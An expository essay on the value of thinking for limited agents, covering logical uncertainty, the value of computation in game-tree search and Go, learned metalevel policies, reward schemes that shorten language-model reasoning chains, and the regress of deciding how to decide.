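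A gardener whose *q* is between 0 and 1 is incoherent, and for her the last step of the argument is doubtful. That step compares calculating with acting by valuing covering at 8 and leaving at 7, but she hasn't yet worked out these figures. Suppose she knows that covering is worth 8 and thinks that leaving is equally likely to be worth 7 or 9. By her own estimates, acting now is worth 8 and calculating first is worth 8.5 − *c*, so she should calculate if *c* is less than 0.5. Her estimate for leaving conflicts with her credence of 0.3 in frost, but the calculation would remove that conflict.

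The informal version of the argument has a related flaw. A burglar can dial any combination on a safe, including the one that opens it, but that doesn't mean he can open it. Similarly, the gardener can cover her seedlings or leave them, but she can't simply do whichever is better, because she doesn't know which that is.

### Schwarz's two replies

Schwarz suggests that calculating may not belong on the same list as covering and leaving, because those are acts and calculating is a process for choosing between acts. An agent should compare it with other such processes, like trusting one's instincts or picking the act with the best worst case. Suppose the gardener's instinct picks the better act 60% of the time. Trusting it is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6, and calculating is worth 8 − *c*, where *c* is the value lost by calculating. So, as one would expect, she should calculate if *c* is less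 than 0.4.

He is not convinced by it, though he thinks someone might still rescue it. If an agent must choose a process before it can choose an act, it seems to need another process for choosing that process, and so on without end. If the series can stop somewhere, it could also stop at the start, with the agent simply going left. Someone who comes to a fork in the road does seem able to go left, go right, or sit down and calculate. Whichever she does will have a psychological explanation, such as habit or instinct, but that is true of all three.

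The 60% figure raises another difficulty. A coherent gardener who knows that her instinct is to leave the seedlings also knows that it is wrong tonight, so trusting it is worth 7 to her. In the discussion below his essay, Schwarz makes a similar point about models by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and his colleagues, in which an agent chooses an algorithm and the algorithm then chooses the act. Computing expected utilities is sometimes worthwhile in these models, but only because the agent is unsure what each algorithm will output. An algorithm's output is a matter of logic, so the agent's credences are already incoherent.

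Schwarz's other reply accepts this. When people ask whether someone should calculate, they have in mind someone who does not already know the answer. Either she does not know her own credences and utilities, in which case it is unclear what she would put into the calculation, or her credences are incoherent. Schwarz finds incoherence more plausible. But the usual arguments for maximising expected utility are about coherent agents, so we cannot assume that an incoherent agent should calculate exactly when calculating maximises expected utility. He concludes that perfect Bayesian agents never calculate anything, and that we need a good model of limited agents before we can say when they should calculate.

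In a notebook entry from 2018, the programmer David MacIver describes a case in which the usual standard breaks down. It involves a puzzle that is hard to solve, though any proposed solution is easy to check. With numbers added, the agent has three options:

- a sure payment of 50;
- a ticket that pays 90 if one particular proposed solution is correct;
- a ticket that pays 100 if the puzzle has any solution at all.

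The agent's credence that the puzzle has a solution is 0.4, and finding out by brute force would cost 30. When offered the sure payment or the 100 ticket, the agent takes the sure payment, because the ticket is worth 40 and knowing the answer would add only 20 to the value of the choice, less than the cost of finding out. When offered the sure payment or the 90 ticket, it checks the proposed solution at almost no cost and, if the solution is correct, takes the ticket. But it must also prefer the 100 ticket to the 90 ticket, which never pays more, so its preferences form a cycle.

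If all three options are available, the agent checks the proposed solution, learns that the puzzle is solvable and takes the 100 ticket. If someone withdraws the 90 ticket, which the agent would not have taken, it goes back to the sure payment. The classical axioms of rational choice forbid both patterns, yet each choice is sensible, because the 90 ticket gives the agent a hint about what is worth checking. A logically omniscient agent needs no such hints, so the axioms don't account for them.

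### Dynamic probability

In practice, people routinely rely on credences in mathematical claims. For example, they can estimate pi by scattering points at random over a square that contains a quarter of a circle and counting how many fall inside the curve. The proportion approaches π/4 as the number of points grows. This is a simple case of the Monte Carlo method, which scientists use for quantities that are hard to compute exactly. A coherent agent would learn nothing about pi from the points, but Icard notes that both Hacking and the philosopher Haim Gaifman gave the method as an example of reasonable practice.

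I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a credence that can change through thought alone, without any new observation, and discussed the idea in 1977 in connection with computer chess. The rules of chess and the position on the board settle whether White can force a win. But a player may put the probability that White can at 60%, then find a strong defence for Black and lower it to 40% without any piece having moved. If thinking can shift a credence as a test does, an agent can ask what a minute of thought is worth, just as it can with a test.

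Under dynamic probability, an agent's evidence and prior no longer determine its credences. Two players with the same prior may look at the same position and disagree only because one has looked further ahead. The idea also doesn't settle which credences are reasonable before the agent starts thinking. A credence of 0.1 in each digit seems sensible and 0.9 in "4" does not, but thinking could change either.

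### Weaker coherence and impossible worlds

In the standard theory, a claim gets probability 1 if it is true in every logically possible case. Hacking proposed keeping the laws of probability but replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. He observed that someone can know one claim, and know that it implies another, without knowing the other, because she has not drawn the inference. Until she does, the implied claim could still be false as far as she knows. In Savage's bet, all ten digits are possible in this sense, so a credence of 0.1 in each obeys the laws.

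Later philosophers described these possibilities as worlds, and Icard reports that they often cite Hacking's paper as the first to suggest using impossible worlds for this purpose. If the digit is 7, the bettor's credences cover one possible world and nine impossible ones. The formulas in Good's proof still work on this longer list, and they give a gain of 9 − *c* for computing the digit.

It is difficult to decide which impossible worlds to include. If every world must obey all the laws of arithmetic, only the world with the right digit remains and the agent is omniscient again. If worlds can break any law, there are worlds in which 1 + 1 = 3 and worlds in which the digit is both 4 and 5, and the laws of probability no longer rule out anything. One could include only worlds whose contradictions are hard to find, but that requires specifying how hard they must be to find.

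Even the figure of 9 − *c* assumes that a correct computation returns the actual digit, since computing it would otherwise be useless. A world in which the digit is 7 but a flawless computation returns 4 is impossible, but so are the nine worlds with wrong digits and matching outputs. The bettor has to exclude the mismatched worlds and keep those nine, and impossibility alone gives no reason to treat them differently.

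### A limited stock of sentences

Gaifman's 2004 paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* restricts the agent's credences to a limited set of sentences instead of adding worlds. The credences only have to respect the logical relations that the agent can establish using sentences from that set.

Suppose the stock contains A, "A implies B" and B. If the agent's credence is 0.9 in each of the first two sentences, its credence in B must be at least 0.8, because the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.2. Suppose instead that A implies C only by way of B, and that the stock contains A and C but not B, "A implies B" or "B implies C". The agent can then have a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in C without making any mistake it could find using only the sentences in the stock.

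The bet on pi fits this pattern. A stock might contain the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", together with the statement that exactly one of them is true. Giving each of the ten a credence of 0.1 satisfies every relation within the stock. Deriving the digit from the definition of pi would involve many intermediate sums, and the stock contains no sentences about those.

Under this proposal, an agent no longer has a single set of credences that stays the same whatever it is thinking about. If the agent adds B and the two implications to the sentences it considers, it cannot keep its credences of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in C while being nearly sure of both implications. The laws of probability do not determine which of these credences should change, or by how much. Gaifman accepts that credences shift with context in this way. This makes it harder for an agent to decide whether to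 think, because deciding which sentences to consider is a large part of deciding what to think about.

### The missing justification

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane objected in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012) that credences like these lack the usual justification, which is that obeying the laws of probability protects an agent from Dutch books. Suppose the digit is 7. A bettor with a credence of 0.1 in each digit will sell, for 1, a ticket that pays 10 if the digit is 7. She loses 9 in every logically possible state, so the argument meant to justify her credences counts against them.

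If we add the nine impossible worlds to the list of states, she no longer loses in every state. But the argument was persuasive because the agent will actually suffer a sure loss. It is much less clear why winning in a world that could not exist should reassure her.

Appealing to accuracy leads to the same trouble. A common scoring method adds up the squared distance of each credence from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. For ordinary uncertainty, if credences break the laws of probability, some set of credences that obeys them scores better in every possible state. But suppose the digit is 7. A credence of 0.1 in each digit gets a penalty of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. A credence of 1 in "7" and 0.1 in each of the other nine gets a penalty of 0.09, although these credences add up to 1.9. In the only logically possible state, the second set of credences, which breaks even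 Hacking's weaker rules, scores better than the first, which obeys them.

The objection counts against any proposal that uses the laws of probability without replacing the argument for them. One possible replacement requires an agent to avoid losing only to bookmakers whose computation is limited to a set amount. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, discusses models of this kind, in which traders have limited computational resources, and Garrabrant and colleagues built their logical inductors on a similar idea.

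This standard suits the bet on pi fairly well. Each digit from 0 to 9 makes up about a tenth of the computed digits of pi, so a bettor who uses a credence of 0.1 for many remote digits should roughly break even against opponents who cannot compute them either. Many mathematical claims have no comparable frequency data. In the 1990s, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that journals would publish "semi-rigorous" proofs giving the probability that a theorem is true and the price of making certain. His imagined example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, with a probability above 0.99999 and a price of $10 billion. MacFie argues that such probabilities would be inherently subjective. If so, two mathematicians could read the same semi-rigorous proof and reasonably disagree about whether the $10 billion was worth spending.

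## The value of a computation

An agent with credences about what a calculation will show can value the calculation as it would a test, and then subtract its cost. The bettor did this when she valued computing the digit of pi at 9 − *c*.

### Thinking as a decision problem

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to J. E. Matheson, who in 1968 applied Howard's theory of the value of information to analysis and computation. I. J. Good independently proposed it the same year as a way for a chess program to decide which lines of play to examine. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose their computations optimally before they act. Eric Horvitz and others developed the idea in the 1980s. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald added an explicit model of the possible results of each computation.

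The metalevel decision problem is choosing which computation to perform next, or whether to stop, while the object-level problem is choosing what to do in the world. Hay and colleagues define the metalevel problem by its states, acts and rewards.

- The state is the agent's credences, as its computations so far have left them.
- The acts are the available computations, plus "stop".
- A computation has a cost and moves the agent to new credences, depending on its result.
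- Stopping ends the problem. The reward is the expected utility of whichever object-level act looks best at that point.

Let $b$ stand for the agent's credences and $\mu_i(b)$ for the expected utility of act $i$ given those credences. The most that the agent can expect from $b$ is

$$V(b) = \max\Big\{\, \max_i \mu_i(b),\;\; \max_C \Big[ -\mathrm{cost}(C) + \sum_e P(e \mid b, C)\, V(b_{C,e}) \Big] \Big\}.$$

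The first term is the value of stopping. The second is the value of the best available computation $C$, averaged over its possible results $e$, assuming the agent continues optimally from its new credences $b_{C,e}$. The value of computation for $C$ is the expression in square brackets minus the value of stopping. An agent should keep computing as long as some computation has positive value, and otherwise act.

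This is the planning formula for tests with "stop" added, and it treats the result of a computation exactly like an observation. The agent therefore needs credences spread over the possible results of its own computations, but a coherent agent would already be certain of the answer to an ordinary sum. Programs that use the formula usually get these credences from experience, such as records of how much earlier computations changed their estimates.

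### Hacking's scientist

Hacking's reply to Savage included the example of a scientist who estimates a quantity by random simulation because computing it exactly would take too long. Icard turns this into a metalevel decision problem. A data scientist must tell the local authorities whether to expect ice on the roads, so they can decide whether to spread chemicals. A correct report of ice is worth 15 and a mistaken one −20. A correct report of no ice is worth 10 and a mistaken one −25. Her credence in ice is 0.5, so the expected value of reporting immediately is −2.5 if she reports ice and −7.5 if she reports no ice.

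She can do three things before she reports.

- She can attempt an exact calculation, at a cost of 2.5. It has a 60% chance of never finishing, which would leave her credence at 0.5. If it finishes, it is equally likely to favour either answer, and her credence in that answer becomes 0.9.
- She can run a simulation, also at a cost of 2.5. It always finishes, but it raises her credence in the answer it favours only to 0.75.
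- She can check whether the exact calculation would finish, at a cost of 1, and then choose between the other two.

If she simulates and the result favours ice, reporting ice is worth 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 20 = 6.25. If the result favours no ice, reporting that is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 25 = 1.25. Each result has probability 0.5, so simulating is worth 3.75 − 2.5 = 1.25.

If the exact calculation finishes, her report is worth 11.5 when the result is ice and 6.5 when the result is no ice. Attempting the calculation without checking is worth 0.2 × 11.5 + 0.2 × 6.5 − 0.6 × 2.5 − 2.5 = −0.4.

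If she checks first, she has a 40% chance of learning that the exact calculation would finish, and doing it is then worth 9 − 2.5 = 6.5. Otherwise she simulates, which is worth 1.25. Checking first is therefore worth 0.4 × 6.5 + 0.6 × 1.25 − 1 = 2.35.

| Plan | Printed in Icard's thesis | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Report ice now | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt the exact calculation | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Simulate | −1.125 | 1.25 |
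| Check first, then choose | 0.825 | 2.35 |

Two of the printed figures do not follow from the thesis's inputs. In the sum for simulating, a result favouring ice contributes 0.75, but it should contribute 0.5 × 6.25 = 3.125. The figure for checking first repeats this mistake and contains a separate arithmetic error, since even a value of −1.125 for simulating would make it 0.925. Icard's main conclusion still holds, because checking first is still the best plan. He also says that the scientist would rather attempt the exact calculation than simulate, but the correct figures reverse that order.

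The check is valuable only because it helps her choose between two other computations; it gives her no evidence about ice. If she could run the simulation after a failed exact calculation, attempting the calculation first would be worth 1.85, which is still less than checking is worth. The best plan also depends on how much each computation reduces her payoff. If the exact calculation and the simulation each reduced it by 7, simulating would no longer be worthwhile, but checking, and then calculating if the check was favourable, would still be slightly better than reporting immediately. If each reduced it by more than 9, she should report ice without doing any computation.

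### Looking one step ahead

Working out the best plan for a larger problem can take far more computation than the plan would save, so many programs use a myopic estimate, which is the value a computation would have if the agent had to act immediately after it. This estimate replaces $V(b_{C,e})$ in the formula above with $\max_i \mu_i(b_{C,e})$. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called this the single-step assumption and used it in a game-playing program, although they showed that it is untenable in general.

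It fails for the data scientist. Relative to reporting now, the myopic estimate is 3.75 for the simulation, 2.1 for the exact calculation and −1 for the check, because the check by itself never changes her report. If she chose by these estimates, she would run the simulation and expect 1.25, when she could have expected 2.35.

Myopic estimates can also stop an agent from thinking at all. Suppose an agent's current best act is worth 50 and an alternative is worth 35 + *X* + *Y*, where *X* and *Y* are each equally likely to be +10 or −10. One computation would reveal *X* and another would reveal *Y*. After learning only *X*, the agent would value the alternative at 45 or 25. Both are below 50, so it would keep its first choice, and learning *X* alone is worth 0, as is learning *Y* alone. But if the agent learns both, there is a 25% chance that the alternative is worth 55, 5 more than the current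 best act. Learning both is therefore worth 1.25.

If each computation reduces the total value by 0.3, the myopic estimate for finding either *X* or *Y* is −0.3, so a myopic agent acts at once. A better plan is to find *X* and stop computing if it is −10. If it is +10, the alternative is worth 45 and could rise to 55, so finding *Y* is worth 2.5 before subtracting the 0.3. On average, this plan uses one and a half computations and is worth 1.25 − 0.45 = 0.80 more than acting immediately.

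Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a myopic agent would compute, an optimal agent would too, so a myopic agent can stop too early but never too late. The optimal agent could also perform one computation and then act, so if that plan is better than stopping now, stopping now cannot be optimal.

Stopping now is optimal if a myopic agent would stop now and in every state it could reach by computing further. The example with *X* and *Y* does not meet this condition, because a myopic agent that had learned that *X* is +10 would keep computing.

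Hay and colleagues propose a less short-sighted method, which they call "blinkered". It considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same act. Since *X* and *Y* both concern the alternative, a blinkered agent would value the plan at 0.80. But the method requires each computation to concern only one act, so it does not cover the data scientist, whose simulation concerns both of her possible reports.

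They compared these methods on simulated problems with 25 acts of unknown quality. For each method, they measured how far the chosen act fell short of the best one and added a penalty for computing. The blinkered method did clearly better than every other method. Lowering the penalty soon stopped helping the myopic agent, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

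### How long an optimal agent can go on thinking

An optimal agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, as an example from Hay and colleagues shows. In their example, with payoffs added here, an agent must choose between two acts, each of which yields 100 if it succeeds. The first succeeds half the time, so it is worth 50. The second succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers these equally likely. The agent can simulate the second act as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts 0.5 from its payoff.

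A simulated success doubles the odds that the second act is the better one, and a simulated failure halves them, so only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. At this cost, the best policy is to continue until the two numbers differ by two, then choose the second act if there are more successes and the first if there are more failures. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and is worth 53.2 after costs, compared with 50 for choosing immediately.

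But the first two simulations may produce one success and one failure, which returns the agent to its initial beliefs. The chance of this is 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but their own success rates imply 4/9.) If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is, because the money already spent can't be recovered. About 7 times in 10,000, the agent will be back at its initial beliefs after 18 simulations. It will then have spent 9, more than the 8.33 that knowing the second act's success rate for certain would have been worth at the outset, but it will still be right to continue.

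In this example, no number of simulations is certain to be enough. Hay and colleagues describe this as showing that an optimal policy may compute forever, which is true only in that sense. Their theorem shows that an optimal policy stops with probability one, and that the number of computations averages at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If the average were higher, the expected cost of computing would exceed the most the agent could expect to gain from it, and acting immediately would be better. Here the limit is 8.33/0.5, or about 17 simulations.

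In other problems, the number of simulations an optimal agent will run has a fixed upper limit. If the second act's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the cost is again 0.5, the limit is 47. Each new result changes the agent's estimate less than the one before, whereas in the first problem each result doubles or halves the odds, however many came before. After 47 simulations, the value of one more is at most its cost, and further simulations can only reduce the value of the next, so the condition for myopic stopping holds.

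### Why choosing computations is not a bandit problem

Many programs for the board game Go chose moves by simulating large numbers of games to the end. They decided which move to try in the next simulation with a method called UCT, which treats each move like an arm of a slot machine that a gambler could pull. Hay and colleagues argue that choosing what to simulate is a different problem from choosing an arm, because a gambler receives what the arm pays, while a simulation takes the same amount of computation whether the simulated move is good or bad.

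The slot machine from the discussion of exploration shows the difference. With two pulls left, the agent gave up 6 in immediate reward to try the uncertain arm and gained an expected 6 later. Now suppose the agent has one real pull left but can simulate the uncertain arm first. The simulation brings the same expected gain of 6, but it uses only computer time, so the agent doesn't give up any immediate reward.

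A method designed for bandits therefore runs too few simulations of acts that currently look bad, since it avoids them as if simulating them reduced the real reward. It also has no rule for stopping, because its designers intended it for an endless series of pulls, whereas an agent with a metalevel problem must eventually stop simulating and act.

The best-known result about bandits fails as well. The statistician John Gittins proved in the 1970s that if the arms are independent and later rewards count for less at a constant rate, the agent can score each arm from its own record alone, and always pulling the highest-scoring arm is optimal. Hay and colleagues show that some metalevel problems have no such scores. In their example, the first option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Examining either of the first two reveals its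 exact value and reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The table gives the expected result of each opening move, assuming the agent continues optimally.

| Value of the known option | Stop now | Examine the first option | Examine the second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Raising the value of the known option can reverse which of the other two is more useful to examine, even though neither has changed. If the known option is worth 1, an agent that finds the second option is worth only 0.25 can take the known option instead, which makes examining the second option more useful. If each option were scored separately, changing the known option could never reverse the order of the other two.

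Hay and colleagues tested their approach on Go by modifying Pachi, a strong program of the time. Their version used an estimate of the value of information to decide which of its possible next moves to simulate, and kept UCT for positions further ahead. It also stopped when no simulation seemed worth the computing time, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. It played against the ordinary UCT version on a small 9 × 9 board, with 1,000 games for each setting, and won 64% of them at 10,000 simulations per move.

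The advantage was greatest for intermediate numbers of simulations. Stopping early led to poorly chosen moves when there were very few simulations, and the simulations it saved added little when there were very many. The 64% may be slightly too high because it comes from a trial that the researchers used to choose the stopping threshold. Part of the gain came from moving simulations between turns rather than choosing them better within a turn.

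### Rationing search in Othello

Russell and Wefald had tried metareasoning on Othello two decades earlier. An Othello program searches a tree of possible continuations and estimates how good the positions are. The standard method, alpha-beta search, examines the tree to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS*, instead chose each step of the search by its estimated value and stopped when no step was worth the computation it required. They reported that it soundly beat alpha-beta while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both programs judged positions in the same way.

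Suppose the program's current best move has an estimated value of α, and it is considering a computation that would revise its estimate for another move. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of the new estimate $x$. The expected benefit of the computation is

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx.$$

Only values above α count, because otherwise the program will keep its current choice. For example, if α is 50 and the new estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 30 and 60, the benefit is about 1.7. If the new estimate could not exceed 50, the benefit would be zero and the program could ignore that part of the tree. A computation about the current best move has value only if it could lower that move's estimate below the second-best move's. These estimates are myopic because they assume the program will move immediately after the computation.

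*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from 1990, describes an improved version called MGSS2. The earlier program examined all the replies to a position at once, but MGSS2 can examine one reply and stop if it estimates that examining another isn't worthwhile. This saves work because a few replies are often enough to show that a line of play is poor. MGSS2 uses statistics that Russell and Wefald had gathered from Othello to estimate how much another reply might change its evaluation of a position.

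MGSS2 played two short tournaments against alpha-beta search from randomly generated starting positions.

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 examined about a fifth as many positions as the shallower search and about a sixtieth as many as the deeper one. Its advantage in time over the deeper search must have been smaller than sixty to one, because it also has to estimate the value of each step before taking it. Russell used approximations for these estimates because, he notes, the exact formula is not easy to evaluate during play.

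The first tournament also had only 16 games and the second only 8, and Russell called the results preliminary. For each opponent, he adjusted the program's assumed penalty for using time until it played at least as well as alpha-beta. The tournaments therefore show how little search the program needed for a given standard of play, but not whether it would have found the right amount of search from a realistic penalty.

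### Learning how much thinking is worth

In *Learning to select computations* (2018), Callaway, Gul and colleagues proposed using training to correct myopic estimates. They observed that, leaving aside the resources that computing uses, the benefit of starting a computation and continuing optimally usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The myopic value of information is the lower limit, since the agent can stop after one step. The value of perfect information is the upper limit, as it is for tests.

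Bayesian metalevel policy search estimates the benefit of a computation as a weighted average of its myopic value, the value of perfect information about everything, and the value of perfect information about only the matters relevant to the computation. It then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost, because the agent may need several computations to get the benefit. The method tries different weights on practice problems and keeps those that lead to the highest reward after costs.

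This can get an agent out of the trap with *X* and *Y*. The myopic value of learning *X* was 0, but the value of perfect information was 1.25. If the estimate subtracts the cost only once, it is positive when the weight on perfect information is above 0.24, and the agent starts to compute.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of small problem.

- In the first, the agent predicted which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. It could sample evidence up to 29 times first. The learned policy was never more than 5.2% worse than the optimal one, and on average it did 20.3% better than a myopic agent.
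- In the second, the agent chose among two to five options after simulating any of them. The learned policy scored 0.6535, or 99.1% of the optimal 0.6596. The blinkered method scored 0.6559 and the myopic one 0.60. An agent that always thought for as long as possible scored only 0.20.
- In the third, the agent planned a route through a branching tree whose rewards it could uncover one at a time, for a price. On trees small enough for the researchers to find the optimal policy, the learned policy achieved 98.4% of its score. Over trees of all sizes, it scored 0.392 per step, compared with 0.307 for the myopic agent.

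In the first problem, the researchers also examined which quantities best predicted the true value of a computation. When the penalty for computing was very small, the value of perfect information had the larger weight. When the penalty was large, the myopic value alone was enough. This makes sense, because an agent that can justify only one or two computations loses little by ignoring later ones.

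In a more realistic test case, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. The manager has one supercomputer, and each run of its weather model simulates one city and takes between 15 minutes and a day. The learned policy led to better decisions than dividing the runs equally among the cities, even after allowing for the few milliseconds it took to choose each run. The improvement was larger with 30 cities. However, equal division is a weak baseline, because it keeps simulating cities whose outcome is already fairly clear.

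This method does estimate the value of thinking. At every step, it calculates what information would be worth given the agent's current credences, and only the weights come from training. In the second problem, Callaway and colleagues compared it with a general-purpose neural network that was given no such estimates and had to learn from rewards alone which computation to perform in each state. The network scored 0.58, less than the myopic agent, despite training on far more problems. This is evidence that explicit estimates made learning easier here, but the network was off-the-shelf, and a better one might have closed the gap.

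The method behind the explicit estimates assumes that the agent has an exact model of what its own computations do, and the time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

### Training language models to think less

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models answer hard questions better if they first write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps. Each token in the chain uses computing time, so a model should write a chain only if the chain is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the time.

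De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models with a reward modelled on the value of computation. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, a chain $z$ of $\ell(z)$ tokens earns

$$\log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma \log \ell(z).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid z, x)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing the chain, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it does so without one. The last term penalises longer chains, with γ set to 0.1. If a chain of 100 tokens raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward is about 1.10 − 0.46 = 0.64. If it raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward is about −0.37.

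In each round of training, the model wrote four chains for each question. The researchers discarded chains that led to wrong answers, kept the remaining chain with the highest reward, and trained the model to write more chains like it. They did this with three small models, on questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction. For comparison, they trained the same models with STaR, a similar method that keeps chains that lead to correct answers, regardless of length.

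| Model | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, new reward | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63.2% | 64.7% | 157 | 123 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.9% | 64.4% | 120 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1% | 60.5% | 157 | 114 |

The new reward cut tokens by 20% to 27% compared with STaR, and the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error. It cut tokens by about 36% compared with untrained models that had only seen a few example chains.

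The new reward shortened the models' reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if Phi-2 could answer it without a reasoning chain. Mistral-7B wrote an average of 32 tokens for easy questions and 125 for hard ones after training with the new reward, compared with 98 and 149 after training with STaR. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects that were not part of the training, models trained with the new reward used 29% to 55% fewer tokens than those trained with STaR. Accuracy stayed about the same for two of the models and fell from 56.3% to 54.5% for Llama-3-8B, a difference that could be due to chance.

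The reward resembles the value of computation, but it depends on the correct answer, so it measures how much a chain actually helped, while the value of computation is the benefit an agent expects before it knows the result. A chain also earns reward for raising the probability of a correct answer that the model would have given anyway. For example, if the model always gives its most probable answer, a chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 earns reward even though the model would have been right without thinking.

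The way the researchers selected chains removed another part of the theory, the comparison between thinking and not thinking that defines the value of computation. The term for answering without a chain is the same for all four chains written for a question, so it cannot affect which of them has the highest reward. The selection therefore favoured short chains that made the correct answer likely.

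In training, these models learn a habit of writing long chains for questions like those on which long chains did well, and short chains for others. They do not calculate the value of a chain before writing it. The habit fits the theory reasonably well on familiar kinds of question, and the results on MMLU suggest that it carries over to some unfamiliar ones. It might involve something like an internal estimate of difficulty, but token counts are not enough to tell whether it does.

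The difference would matter if a correct choice became ten times as valuable while the penalty for computation stayed the same. The formulas in MGSS2 and in Callaway and colleagues' method would immediately give further computation a higher value, and both programs would compute for longer, although the learned weights might no longer be the best ones. The language models have no such formula, and their training didn't link the length of a chain to the importance of the question, so they would have to be retrained with a smaller γ.

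## Deciding how to decide, and how the regress is stopped

The formula for the value of a computation subtracts a penalty for each computation, but not for evaluating the formula itself. The data scientist's best plan for reporting on ice was worth 2.35, compared with −2.5 for reporting ice immediately. If finding that plan had reduced her payoff by 5, she would have done better to report immediately. She could first ask whether looking for the best plan was worthwhile, but answering that would take time too. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises this as an objection to metareasoning as a model of limited agents. If an agent is penalised for evaluating its policies, it should also be penalised for the search that weighs the policies against those penalties.

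### The regress as an argument

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described the problem in 1949, in a passage that Icard quotes, and Savage raised it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage thought it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but he suspected that any formal attempt to do so would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The argument can take this form:

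1. An agent acts rationally only if it first deliberates rationally about what to do.
2. Deliberating is itself an act.
3. An agent therefore deliberates rationally only if it first deliberates rationally about how to deliberate, and so on without end.
4. No agent can complete an endless series of deliberations before it acts.
5. Therefore, no agent ever acts rationally.

People do sometimes act rationally, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the first. He imagined a hero who reflects intelligently on what to do, which means considering what is relevant and ignoring what isn't. If the hero could do this only after reflecting on how best to reflect, he could never begin. Ryle concluded that someone can apply a standard without first thinking about it, much as a fluent speaker follows rules of grammar without consulting them.

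An agent that had to decide how to decide at every level could never start, even if each level took much less effort than the one below. If deciding takes 1 unit of effort, deciding how to decide takes 0.1, the next level takes 0.01 and so on, the total is only about 1.11. But each deliberation has to come after the one above it, and there is no highest one.

In 1991, the economist Barton Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, the hierarchy settles to a fixed point, where adding another level changes nothing. A theorist could then describe the agent's choice as optimal at every level at once. The agent would still have no first step, so a working agent needs something it does without deliberating about it. The other replies to the regress differ mainly in what this undeliberated step is.

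### When nobody should consult the theory

Icard finds a contradiction that doesn't depend on an endless series. He argues that these three claims cannot all be true:

- In any choice, an agent can consult decision theory to find out what to do.
- Consulting the theory is a form of deliberation.
- In some choices, the theory implies that the agent should not deliberate at all.

A driver heading at top speed towards a fork between two highways illustrates the third claim. Any decision theory that accounts for the drawbacks of thinking will imply that she should pick a road immediately. But if she consults the theory to find this out, she is no longer picking immediately. The claims conflict only if "can consult" means that she can consult the theory and still do what it implies she should, but a guide to action should at least make that possible.

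Icard gives up the first claim. The theory can still be right about the driver, and other people can use it on her behalf. An engineer who designs a self-driving car can work out in advance that it should not deliberate at such forks. A driving instructor can use the theory afterwards to assess what the driver did. Icard thinks such assessments are useful even if she could not have done better at the time, because they can improve her later choices.

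These uses of the theory require different lists of options. An engineer can consider any program the machine could run, but someone who is deliberating should consider only things she knows how to do. "Take the route that leads out" is useless advice to a person in a maze, though "try the leftmost path first and go back if it fails" may help. Similarly, Savage's bettor should consider computing the digit of pi only if he knows how.

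### Ignoring the cost of the last decision

Hacking did not think the regress was a paradox. In his reply to Savage, he accepted that a person can count the cost of thinking at as many levels as she likes, as long as she ignores the cost of the highest one. His example was a programmer who spends ten minutes with a pencil deciding whether to run a simulation or an exact calculation, either of which may take hours of computer time. Hacking argued that practical estimates of cost are accurate only to one or two per cent, so "the cost of meta-thinking gets rounded off".

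This reply holds the top level fixed by assuming it takes no time. If the computer needs ten hours, ten minutes is 1.7% of that, and Hacking's programmer can reasonably ignore it. If the two methods take one minute each, she would do better to pick one at random. Icard objects that Hacking gives no way to tell when the time spent at the top level is small enough to ignore, and finding out could take another calculation.

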